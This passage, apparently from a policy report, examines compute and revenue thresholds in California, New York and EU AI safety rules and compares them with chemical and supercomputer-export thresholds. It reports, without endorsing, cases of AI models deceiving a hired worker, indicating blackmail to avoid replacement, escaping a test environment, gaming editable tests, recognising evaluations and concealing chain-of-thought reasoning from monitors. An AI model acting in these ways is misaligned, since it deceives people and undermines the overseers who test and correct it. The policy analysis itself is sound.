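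| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |

Deception is the only item in the enacted list that a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt. The July version of the clause depended only on whether the model had deceived its developer. The final wording also requires the episode to show that catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer will usually make that judgment itself, because it has the evidence.

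### The stories beside the numbers

The stories about AI escaping control stayed in the record throughout. The September analysis retold the boat-racing example and compared it with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the workshop floods. It also described two tests. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be visually impaired. In the other, Claude was told that an engineer having an affair would soon replace it, and indicated that it would blackmail him. The committee's analyst added that these behaviours came from research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. A few pages later, the analyst explained that the bill's coverage depended on a compute total and a revenue figure.

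The enacted text separates the two in the same way. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to deaths, injuries or damage above the stated amounts by doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third, as worded in AGORA's copy, is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

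The compute and revenue figures determine which companies are large developers, and the definition then sets the subjects their frameworks must address. Before an incident, no official has to judge whether a particular model might evade control.

The definition still has some legal force. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by publicly denying any risk of losing control of its model when its own researchers had recorded such a risk, whatever the model's test scores.

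The drafters treated the numbers as open to revision. By 1 January 2027, and yearly after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These considerations closely follow the advisers' practical tests. The law aims to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", meaning the most advanced ones, but a definition could do that and still be a poor guide to danger. The September analysis interprets the provision as allowing criteria based on capabilities, but doesn't mention propensities.

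### New York's change of trigger

New York's RAISE Act originally resembled SB 1047. It applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed on amendments that replaced training cost with California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue. Hochul presented the law as a common benchmark with California, which explains the matching figure but doesn't show that revenue is a better guide to danger than training cost.

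The two tests can classify the same developer differently. Suppose a start-up with rich investors and almost no sales spends $300 million on training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The original test would have placed it under the Act's full duties, but under the amended law it has only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. A software company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a similar model for $80 million would have escaped the original Act but now has the full duties. Training cost at least measured what a company had put into its models, whereas revenue measures what it can afford to spend on compliance.

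There are practical arguments for using revenue instead of training cost. Bommasani and colleagues found monetary cost hard to compare between developers, and companies already calculate revenue for their accounts. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed training cost also buys more operations, so a cost test would exempt larger and larger models. A revenue test avoids that problem, though inflation will slowly lower the threshold in real terms.

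### How far lawmakers converged

All five instruments use a compute threshold to help decide whom they cover, and the three state laws now share both the same compute threshold and the same revenue threshold of $500 million. The states settled on the revenue figure after trying or considering a $100 million training-cost threshold, no financial threshold, and a $100 million revenue threshold. The $500 million figure came more from lobbying in California and imitation in New York than from any finding about risk.

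Most AI legislation does not rely on compute thresholds, tests or incident reports. MultiState (2025) counted 1,102 AI-related bills in American states in 2025, of which only about a dozen, in nine states, concerned the kind of safety risk these measures target. Another 33 were broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's law, which requires care to prevent discrimination by automated decisions, and 320 were about deepfakes. Legislators can address a biased hiring program by regulating hiring, but the risk of a model evading control is not tied to a particular use, which helps to explain why legislators worried about that risk turned to the size of the model.

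The record therefore supports the claim that legislators converged on measurable proxies for one group of laws, and mainly for deciding what those laws cover. Legislators moved away from a rule in SB 1047 that required judgment about which models are acceptable, and let companies set the thresholds instead. They kept the old stories about the danger but shortened them into legal definitions, and the federal order and all three state laws explicitly name evasion of control.

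## What do training-compute thresholds miss about misalignment?

Lawmakers have used compute thresholds to decide which models their advanced AI laws cover, mostly without justifying the figure they chose. Researchers have since debated these thresholds. Nearly all of them accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely. The case for using it this way is weaker for misalignment than for weapons or hacking.

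### The case for compute

The fullest defence of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which starts from a chain of correlations. More training compute generally lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting data such as the next piece of a text, in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage, whether a criminal misuses it or the model itself pursues misaligned objectives. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so any failure does more harm.

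Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They prefer it mainly for the practical reasons that won compute thresholds support in 2023: developers can estimate the total in advance, others can check it, and small developers are spared because reaching a threshold is expensive. At 2024 rental prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. They add that cutting compute to stay under a threshold normally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on one particular test with little loss of ability. Firms that rent out computing capacity could also confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

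They conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Compute should determine which models a company must test and tell regulators about, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the company needs. Some precautions, such as strong security, can begin at the compute threshold if the company may drop them once the model proves harmless.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a response to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, defends the same two-stage system on grounds of cost. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, so requiring them for every new model would hurt start-ups, and thousands of the models tested would foreseeably pose no risk. Regulators could count users instead, but only after release, which may be too late.

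Training compute can in principle be verified independently, but this advantage is still mostly potential. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that existing rules rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud firms keep billing records of chip-hours, network traffic and power, and software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and one cloud firm's records don't cover a developer's own data centres or the whole of a job split among several providers.

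### How a capable model stays below the threshold

Better data, algorithms and model designs keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. If that number falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t operations in t years. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. If g is 6, it will take 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Both are below the European threshold of 10^25.

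The value of g is not well known. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 25 months |
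| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | About 7 months |

The highest estimate, a sixtyfold gain each year, is hard to believe as a lasting rate. Heim and Koessler calculate that a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. After three years of such gains, one A100 would need only about two and a half weeks to train a model that had once needed 10^26 operations. Even the lowest estimate is a problem for a fixed threshold, since the compute needed to train a given model would fall from the American threshold to below the European one in about two years.

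Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. Together with threefold efficiency gains a year, that would cut the cost of a $70 million model to about $1 million in three years. Small firms that a threshold exempts could then build models that only rich companies could build before.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can cover more and more models while missing some that are as capable as the most advanced models of a few years earlier.

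Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. If lawmakers fear one particular ability, such as helping an amateur grow a pathogen, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If they fear unknown abilities that will appear first in the most advanced models, it should rise as those models use more compute. Loss of control gives them reason to do both. Nobody knows which abilities a model would need to escape oversight, so regulators have reason to watch the most advanced models, and once one model has those abilities, models trained with less compute will probably gain them too.

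#### Training after the main run

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, which is called pre-training. Developers then improve it through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and through reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more compute would, and that fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training when they wrote. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 1 per cent for fine-tuning, the total of 6.06 × 10^25 is well under a threshold of 10^26, but the model may have the abilities one would expect from 3 × 10^26 operations or more.

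Heim and Koessler nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning added little to the total, and remeasuring every modified version would burden the many firms that adapt other companies' models. They suggested that regulators judge finished products when setting a threshold, and perhaps leave a margin of about a factor of ten.

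That advice has become less sound because developers came to rely much more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its models in late 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models appeared almost three years apart. He inferred that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5.

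Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a similar comparison that December, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家. He compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

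Kaplan was arguing against a rival's proposal to use loss as an industry limit, and he could choose his examples. But the loss figures for these models were OpenAI's own. Loss also connects compute to capability in Heim and Koessler's chain, and in these models that connection was weak.

Despite advice to count pre-training alone, New York, Illinois and California include later training in their compute totals. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the California rule, and a recital to the EU's AI Act similarly counts the compute used to improve a model before release. This closes part of the gap, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning still counts the same as one spent on predicting text, even if it adds far more capability.

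#### Distillation

Ansari lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the ways to get around a compute threshold. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, 10^24 to generate training examples with it, and 5 × 10^24 to train a small model on those examples. The European recital counts the generation of synthetic data, so the small model's total is at least 6 × 10^24. But the recital does not say whether the operations that trained the large model count too. If they don't, the small model is below both the European and the American thresholds, even though it gets much of its ability from a run that exceeded both and may have picked up some of the large model's undesirable behavior.

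#### Compute spent when a model runs

Developers can improve a finished model's answers by using more compute for inference (running the model), for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models trained above it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. Ansari also surveyed the EU's AI Act, President Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them counts inference.

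Ord notes that the benefits of extra inference compute level off unless researchers find ways past each plateau, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might require large computing clusters, which are easier to monitor.

A regulator can't simply add inference compute to the training total. Training happens before release, but inference compute depends on how each customer uses the model. The same model could therefore be below the threshold for a customer who asks it to summarise emails and above it for one who has it work on a problem for a week.

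### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far fewer. They included models that had advanced what AI could do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems did more of the algorithm research, even if training runs did not grow much.

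This is the company's own account, and it gives no total for any model, so outsiders can't tell how close each one came to the threshold or how Anthropic counted its reinforcement learning. A company also benefits from looking more efficient than its competitors. On the other hand, McCandlish was admitting that a definition his company had supported in California left out most of its new models. He also said that Anthropic now favoured a threshold of 10^25 for large developers and expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of them. If so, some of the models presumably used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which the European threshold would already cover.

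The word "most" suggests that Anthropic may have trained at least one model above 10^26, which would make it a frontier developer. But the duties in the state laws, including the duty to report that a model has deceived its developer, apply largely to frontier models. The threshold can thus cover a company but leave out most of the models it releases. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes.

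### Equal compute, different aims

Better accounting could fix some of these failures. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which is a more accurate proxy but much harder to measure. But even with a perfect measure of capability, a regulator would learn little about misalignment.

A training-compute total doesn't measure the reward, training environment or supervision, all of which can affect whether a model learns to cheat. Two companies could each train a coding agent with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The first rewards its agent whenever a program passes its tests, and lets the agent edit the tests. The second keeps the tests where the agent can't change them and has engineers read a sample of its work. The first agent may learn that changing a test is the quickest way to earn a reward, while the second gets no practice at it. Both might still do equally well on a test of hacking or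 biology.

Kaplan warned in December, IT之家 reports, that flawed reward environments can directly lead agents to chase scores or develop misaligned behaviour, and that a limit on pre-training alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Such a limit could then encourage the training most likely to cause these problems. The American and European compute totals include reinforcement learning, which weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a developer close to a threshold will want to use its remaining operations where they add the most capability.

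OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a failure that came from what a model had learned to do. The company had trained the model for long-running tasks and let some of its staff use it. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, and then restored limited access.

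OpenAI did not present a comparison with a similar model trained for short tasks, so readers can't tell from its account how much of the trouble came from the training and how much from the length of the work, neither of which would appear in a compute total.

A customer can also change a model's risk after training without changing its training compute. Ansari describes how software that lets a model use tools, keep a memory and act repeatedly can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. A model in a chat window can suggest a command that would delete a company's database. If the company gives the same model an administrator's password and nobody checks its work, the model can run the command itself.

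### Does misbehaviour rise with scale?

Compute could still be a useful proxy for misalignment if larger models reliably behaved worse, but in the clearest recent results they behaved better. IT之家 reports that Kaplan cited results from an automated misalignment test that Anthropic had published for several models. The scores, where lower is better, fell as the pre-trained model got bigger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The drop from the smallest to the largest is about 16 per cent. If the scores are right, a regulator who examines only the largest models will miss the ones that behave worse.

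Four models from one company are weak evidence. They probably differ in more than size, since Fable 5.2 has a different version number and may have been trained differently. The 0.09 gap between Haiku and Sonnet could be noise, and the reported scores have no margins of error. Kaplan himself said that the models' growing awareness of being evaluated makes the results harder to interpret, since larger models may score better partly because they recognise the test.

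A model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm. Suppose a large model attempts a harmful act a fifth less often than a small one but succeeds twice as often when it tries. Given equal opportunities, the large model succeeds 60 per cent more often. Customers would probably also give it more opportunities, because it is better at its work. The strongest reason to connect compute with misalignment is that compute gives some indication of how much damage a misaligned model could do, even if it does not indicate whether the model is misaligned.

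Scale may also make misalignment harder to detect. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which developers can read for signs of bad intentions. Kaplan acknowledged that more capable pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked to. He still thought developers could track particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a test environment, if they improved the separate monitoring models as the models being monitored grew.

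Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was less hopeful. He expected current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when they are being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Both men work for companies that build these models, and Pachocki was forecasting. But if they are right, regulators have good reason to scrutinize the largest models regardless of how often those models misbehave, because people are more likely to miss it when they do.

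Behaviour may not change steadily in one direction as models get larger. Heim and Koessler cite studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain tasks, and on some of those tasks even larger models did better again. A trend across four models in 2026 could also reverse.

### Objections to compute as a filter

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, was head of research at the AI company Cohere when she published an essay against them in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised the argument for policymakers. Thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, where a low birth weight or a nearby obstacle has a clear, well-documented relationship with harm. In AI, compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability is only loosely related to risk, which also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model.

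Some of the evidence in Cohere's paper is weaker than it looks. The paper lists small models that outperform large ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B. The numbers in those names are billions of weights, and a developer can train a small model for longer, so the size ratio exaggerates the difference in compute. These comparisons are also often between a newer model and an older one, so they partly show that developers have become more efficient, which is a reason to update a threshold but not necessarily to abandon it.

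Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what a threshold is for. If compute only selects models for closer review, some of her objections are much weaker. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and in Europe can contest the classification. Critics also say that compute thresholds distract regulators from present harms such as discrimination. Defenders agree that those harms need other rules, but a threshold that selects a few large models doesn't prevent anyone from writing them.

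The objection that developers can game compute thresholds is harder to dismiss. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute will get a weaker model, but reinforcement learning, distillation and extra inference can now make up some of the loss. So far, there is little sign that companies aim to finish just below a threshold. McCandlish attributed Anthropic's low totals to efficiency, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to announce them.

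Hooker's point that capability isn't risk also holds, though it applies mostly to the tests that follow the compute threshold. Defenders of the threshold say these tests will pick out the dangerous models among those above it. This is plausible for biological weapons, because testers can check whether a model gives an amateur real help. For misalignment, it works only if the tests examine what a model tends to do, which the European code makes optional and the state laws barely mention.

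Her most serious objection concerns the models below the threshold, because nobody is required to look at them again. A later test can clear a harmless model that the filter selected, but it can't find a dangerous one that the filter missed. If a company releases ten models, two of them above the threshold, and misalignment is unrelated to size, the filter will on average select only a fifth of the misaligned models. A regulator might accept that if the two largest could do nearly all the damage. Anthropic's disclosure makes this harder to assume, since the company says that some of its models below 10^26 advanced the frontier.

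In 2024, after OpenAI's o1 had shown how much a model could gain from reasoning for longer, Transformer suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps inference. Its other suggestion was to cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did, though the article called this "a bit of a fudge". Matching abilities would cover an efficient model that is as capable as a large one, but it would not distinguish a well-behaved model from a misaligned one with the same abilities.

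For misalignment, training compute may be a better basis for deciding which companies to regulate than which models. A developer that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations has the money, staff and methods to make its smaller models dangerous too. If its duties covered all its advanced models, the compute used to train each one would matter much less, and start-ups that had never trained a model on that scale would still be exempt. The rule would miss a new company that built equally capable models with less compute, which becomes more likely as training becomes more efficient.

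## What happened when earlier regulators used quantity triggers?

Chemical safety law has used quantities as triggers for decades. European law counts the chemicals on a whole site, not in a single tank, and a rule that covered an AI developer for everything it trains would be similar. From the early 1990s until 2006, the United States also used a number much like today's compute thresholds to control computer exports. Those controls are the closer precedent, but they became outdated. The chemical rules have lasted better, though serious accidents have happened outside their lists.

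### How a chemical site is counted

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town contaminated when a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Its annex sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for most of the dangerous substances and classes of substance it lists. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with at least 25 tonnes is in the upper tier.

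Every operator covered by the European Union directive must tell the authorities which dangerous substances it holds, in what quantity and form, and what lies around the site. It must also write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows that they have taken the necessary measures against them, and must review it at least every five years. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, according to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

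With separate thresholds alone, a firm could store slightly less than the limit of a dozen poisons and escape the rules. The annex therefore has an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its threshold (Q) and adds the results:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

The directive applies if the total is 1 or more. Suppose a plant holds 3 tonnes of substances in the most acutely toxic category, which has thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes, and 25 tonnes in the next category, which has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. Neither quantity reaches its lower threshold, but the lower-tier sum is 3/5 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the directive covers the plant. The upper-tier sum is 3/20 + 25/200 = 0.275, so the plant stays in the lower tier.

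Operators calculate this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. A site that scores 0.9 for toxic substances and 0.9 for flammable ones is outside the directive, even though a fire there could release the toxic ones.

Operators must count the largest amount of a dangerous substance likely to be present at any one time. This includes substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control, even if the operator never makes them on purpose. An operator may ignore an amount of 2 per cent of the threshold or less, such as 100 kilograms where the threshold is 5 tonnes, but only if the substance is kept where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

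### What a tonne stands for

These thresholds give different substances very different weights. The lower-tier threshold is 0.3 tonnes for phosgene, a poison gas, and 500 tonnes for methanol, so one tonne of phosgene counts as much as about 1,670 tonnes of methanol. The annex also weights each variety of dioxin by its toxicity, using World Health Organization factors, and the weakest varieties count 0.0003 times as much as the strongest. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, has four pairs of thresholds, with lower-tier figures from 10 to 5,000 tonnes depending on its composition, purity and results in explosion tests.

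The weights still involve judgment. In the upper tier, a tonne of phosgene counts as much as about 6,670 tonnes of methanol, four times the lower-tier ratio, although the chemicals are equally poisonous in both tiers. American regulators also set different thresholds for chlorine from European ones. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety standard, which protects workers, applies from 1,500 pounds (about 0.7 tonnes). The Environmental Protection Agency's risk-management programme, which protects the public nearby, applies from 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes). The chlorine thresholds in the American and European rules differ by a factor of up to fifteen.

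Someone who thinks a chemical threshold is wrong can at least argue from laboratory evidence, and the European Union directive provides a procedure for this. The Commission assesses whether a listed substance could in practice cause a major accident, based on factors such as its physical form, how it would disperse and its concentration in a mixture. If the substance could not, the Commission may propose legislation to remove it from the directive's scope.

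### Quantity as a reason to ask questions

Other chemical rules use quantity to decide how much a company must disclose. Under REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it. The required safety data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The one-tonne threshold applies to substances whose dangers nobody has yet studied well, and a larger volume is treated as a sign that more people are exposed and that there is more reason to study those dangers.

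The American Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution, also uses annual quantity triggers. A plant in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees must generally report its releases of a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Some persistent toxic chemicals have much lower thresholds, such as 10 pounds for mercury.

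A reporting threshold can distort the record it creates. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and 24,000 the next, and releases 2,000 pounds both years. If the threshold is 25,000 pounds processed, the register shows 2,000 pounds released in the first year and nothing in the second. In 2008 the environmental economist Lori Bennear used data from Massachusetts to show that plants dropping out like this could explain a sizeable part of the state's apparent fall in toxic releases. A plant may drop out to avoid reporting or simply because it needs less of the chemical, and the register alone doesn't show which. Likewise, if an AI developer's models stopped appearing in reports because they fell below 10^26 operations, the reports alone wouldn't show whether the developer was avoiding the requirement or simply needed less compute.

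### Accidents the lists missed

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, published a study in 2002 of 167 serious accidents caused by runaway chemical reactions since 1980. The accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved chemicals that the federal process-safety rules did not cover. The study looked only at the kind of accident that a list of substances handles worst, so that share is a poor guide to chemical accidents in general. But it does show a weakness in regulating by list. A list of individual chemicals and quantities can't easily capture the danger that a fairly safe substance will react violently with another, or decompose when a cooling system fails. The European provision on substances that form when a process runs out of control deals with part of the problem.

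In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas, detonated some of the ammonium nitrate kept there. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. Ammonium nitrate was on neither of the two federal lists. The risk-management programme covered the company because of its ammonia tanks, so the company's official plan dealt with an ammonia leak rather than an ammonium nitrate explosion.

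Adding ammonium nitrate to a list would not have been enough without a suitable threshold. The store held about 40 to 60 tons. The European lower-tier threshold for ordinary fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes, more than twenty times that amount, so Seveso III would not have covered the store for its ammonium nitrate either. Much of the danger came from circumstances such as the wooden bins and building, and the homes, school and nursing home nearby. A tonnage threshold could not account for these, much as a compute total can't show whether a customer has given a model an administrator's password.

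### Supercomputers by the number

In the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export supercomputers because officials worried that rival states would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Officials measured a computer's power in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and set the first limit at 195. MTOPS measures a machine's speed, whereas the thresholds in AI law are based on the total number of operations used in training.

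The limit suited the market at first. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history for Congress, reports that the world had only a few supercomputers, that American firms had made almost all of them, and that their power was in the low hundreds of MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine was at least thirty times as powerful as one of the original supercomputers.

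Officials kept raising the limit to stay ahead of ordinary machines.

| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licences for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in the same group of countries |
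| 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in the same group |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Civilian and military buyers in the same group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new formula |

The table doesn't follow one rule throughout, because the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) redefined a supercomputer, while the limits from 1996 onward governed sales to particular countries. The fairest comparison is for civilian buyers, whose limit rose 27-fold in about six years, from 7,000 to 190,000. The bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) set the 85,000 limit, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* misdates to 2000. That limit replaced the one of 28,000 in the bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), published only fourteen weeks earlier.

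#### Clusters

Between those two rules, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that the whole system was ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explained that buyers could link many weaker computers into a cluster. People had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit for a single machine sold to China or Russia. One of these clusters was at a research centre in India, which was in the same country group as China and Russia. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure, partly because it did not account for clusters.

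Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. But they said that China and India had the expertise to build clusters. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Governor Newsom later saw the same danger in a law covering only the largest AI models.

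The bureau then cited clustering as one reason to raise the limit to 85,000. The higher limit spared exporters from applying for licences to sell machines whose power a buyer could obtain anyway, but it did nothing to control clusters.

#### What the limits measured

A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments considered two bases for limiting computer exports, the computing power that dangerous uses need and the power that buyers can get elsewhere. According to GAO, the study found important national security uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. It also judged that controlling computers below 7,000 would cost too much and become increasingly ineffectual. The 1996 limit for civilian buyers was 7,000.

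After that, the limits rose as faster computers came on the market. GAO reported the Commerce Department's position that controls could be effective only above the performance available from foreign suppliers. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite reports that Intel's Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 of those chips had a performance of about 190,000 MTOPS, which was the new limit. GAO complained in 2000 that the President's reports did not explain how the military uses possible at the new limits would affect national security, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again found the analysis inadequate.

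The auditors' request was hard to meet because computing power is only one part of a weapons programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and that a country can't simulate a nuclear explosion well without secret data from real tests. A fast computer was therefore much more useful to a state that already had the data, a difference that MTOPS didn't measure.

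The limits also kept creating enforcement work after they had stopped being useful. In January 2002 the official in charge of export enforcement testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections of computers already sent to China, including machines no longer advanced enough to need control.

#### Why it took so long to change the measure

In 1995 the Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but officials didn't replace it until 2006. From 1999 the government committed to reviewing and updating its policy every six months, but the updates mostly changed the threshold and kept MTOPS as the measure.

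Congress had also written the measure into law. A 1998 defence act made the President justify each increase in the MTOPS limit for sales to countries of concern, and imposed notification and inspection duties on those sales. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the act required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

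The government considered several replacements, including counting processors and measuring how quickly a machine moved data through its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that all of them were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. The bureau wanted a better measure of national security significance, but it could only use one that companies could calculate and officials could check.

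The chosen formula multiplies a computer's peak speed in high-precision arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. Results are in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second after the adjustment, and the limit was 0.75. A vector machine therefore needed a licence for countries of concern if its peak was above about 0.83 teraflops, while other machines needed one only above 2.5 teraflops.

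The weights reflected a judgment that vector machines were more valuable for national security work, and a rough comparison of how the two types performed on real applications. They helped officials concentrate on specialised machines that only a few firms could make. But anyone could still build a cluster out of uncontrolled parts. The bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It set the limit with them in mind, partly solving its problem by controlling fewer machines.

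Some outdated thresholds remained after this reform. One anti-terrorism control began at 6 MTOPS, about the power of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s, and the bureau converted it into 0.00001 weighted teraflops. Another provision exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. By 1998 the general control level had risen to 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer applied to anything, but officials updating the general level had "repeatedly overlooked" it.

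### Operations are not tonnes

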